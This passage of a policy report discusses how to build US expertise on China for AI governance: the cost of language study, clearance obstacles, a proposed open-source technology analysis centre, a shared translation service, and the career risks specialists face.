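Long stays in China are fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* puts university language courses at $300 to $500 a month and living costs in Beijing or Shanghai at about $1,200 a month. At those prices, 50 students could spend two years there for roughly $2 million, about a sixth of the grant that IAPS received in 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks full-time students can learn to hold a conversation in 6 to 18 months but need at least several years to master formal written Chinese. After two years, many of the 50 would therefore still be unable to read regulations reliably, though they could interview officials.

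Clearer guidance would help students who wrongly believe that living in China rules them out of government work, but it would do less for applicants whom agencies actually reject. CNAS's *America must invest in expertise and skills to compete with China* (2019) described long delays for applicants with international experience and frequent denials for those with family overseas. More training also achieves little if graduates can't find work. Chen's *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?* (2026) lists a lack of career paths among the reasons for the decline in American expertise on China, so fellowships that lead to jobs are more useful than those that only provide a certificate.

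### A national centre for monitoring foreign technology

CSET's most ambitious proposal is a National Science and Technology Analysis Center that would use public sources to study foreign research. In *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues want it to be independent, like the National Science Foundation. They argue that intelligence agencies favour secret sources and that the law limits what those agencies can share with outsiders. The Center would help the government decide which research to fund, forecast new technologies and detect unwanted transfers of American technology. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, imagined hundreds of analysts, half near Washington and half near innovation hubs elsewhere.

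CSET gives no budget. If 300 analysts each cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $60 million, or about a quarter of BIS's 2026 budget.

To show the need for the center, Murdick told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 11 May 2022 that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analysing open sources on science and technology. Another CSET brief puts the number at about 100,000, including field operatives. Both figures cover all of science and technology, so they don't show how many people follow American AI. The Chinese word qingbao (情报) means both "intelligence" and "information", according to the same brief, so the totals may include people whom an American agency would call librarians. China also uses this system to acquire foreign technology. The figures are good evidence that China takes the work seriously, but they don't help much in estimating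 how many analysts the United States needs.

The proposal has made slow progress. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in October 2023 William Hannas of CSET was still calling American efforts to monitor foreign science "frankly pathetic". Murdick had presented monitoring as one of three tools, along with speeding up American innovation and slowing competitors down, so a center built to his design might well intensify the race. None of the tasks that Chhabra and colleagues list concerns dangerous AI. Congress could add tasks that do, such as tracking Chinese safety tests and accident reports, at little extra cost.

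### Shared translation

In *What is Beijing thinking?*, Seth (2026) describes a disjointed US network of government programmes, think tanks and independent researchers who translate and interpret Chinese policy. After the May 2026 summit, the White House described a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity", but Beijing used the first phrase and omitted the second. Analysts in separate offices can easily spend days comparing the same statements without knowing of one another's work.

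The US government once did much of this work for everyone through its Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media during the Cold War. Chhabra and colleagues write that many people considered the service a major strategic asset. Cheng (2020) explains in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that by 2020 its successor's material was available only on government-approved computers, and proposes an "air traffic controller" to direct researchers to the best sources.

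AI has made translation cheap, so a new translation service should spend most of its money on other work. It could save the Chinese original on the day of publication, in case the authorities delete it, and have a specialist check the important sentences and note the document's legal force. Outsiders could then correct mistakes before several think tanks repeated them. The service would cost far less than a national center, and a university or foundation could start it without waiting for Congress.

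### Who could start soonest?

Chinese-born researchers already have the skill that takes longest to learn, and some also know how chips work. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it lists to require a security clearance, so those think tanks could hire these researchers now. Government jobs are harder to get, because close ties to China can disqualify even US citizens. The security concern is real, since Beijing can pressure relatives who still live in China. But 80,000 Hours also reports extra scrutiny in jobs that need no clearance, where the case for it is weaker.

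Visas are another obstacle. CSET's *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023) recommends that Washington consider raising the per-country limits on employment-based green cards, partly because the American chip industry depends on foreign workers.

Courses for people already in related jobs could also help quickly. A China specialist could probably learn within months what limits chip production and which abilities make a model dangerous, whereas an engineer would need years to learn to read Chinese policy well. That favours teaching the China specialists first. Engineers who learn export law but no Chinese can still assess licence applications at BIS, and AI translation has made them more useful. Neither group would become expert in the other's subject, but each would make fewer basic mistakes and know when to ask for help.

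### Career routes and their risks

80,000 Hours recommends careers in this field to people who are well suited to them, although it calls its investigation "shallow". It suggests technical safety research, policy work at AI companies, research at think tanks and translation. Citizenship affects the choice, because foreigners find it hard to get the most influential posts at Chinese think tanks, which have a more direct route to their government than Western think tanks have to theirs. A mix of nationalities is often an advantage for coordination between China and the West.

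One warning is that the median person will have little impact. 80,000 Hours gives four conditions for having a large impact: the person is in the right place at the right time, the person has good judgement and enough expertise, AI turns out to matter greatly, and coordination is possible but would not happen anyway. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four holding for one person would be about 6 percent.

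A training programme is more likely to succeed than any one of its graduates, because the first two conditions vary from person to person and only one graduate needs to meet both. Among ten graduates, the chance that at least one does is about 94 percent. The last two conditions depend on the world and are the same for every graduate, which lowers the programme's overall chance of success to about 24 percent. The programme can therefore be a good investment even if most of its graduates achieve little.

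The second warning is that people who act alone can do harm. 80,000 Hours advises against broad outreach in China partly because first impressions there are hard to reverse and the government may permanently blacklist an organisation. An early translation of "effective altruism", a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, sounded like a foreign political ideology. The danger grows with the number of people involved. If each of 20 newcomers has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging a risky step and taking it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. A programme that trains more specialists should therefore also put them in touch with one another and with experienced people who can talk them out of bad ideas.

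Ties to China may also close off government jobs. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit could count against applicants for some Western government posts, and is unsure how much a longer stay hurts. Working for a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, such as Z.ai or Huawei, could make it harder to get a security clearance later. Some Chinese public-sector jobs exclude people who have studied abroad for more than six months, so a student can lose options in both countries. Anyone who may want a government career would benefit from asking people inside the relevant agency before moving to Beijing or accepting a job there.
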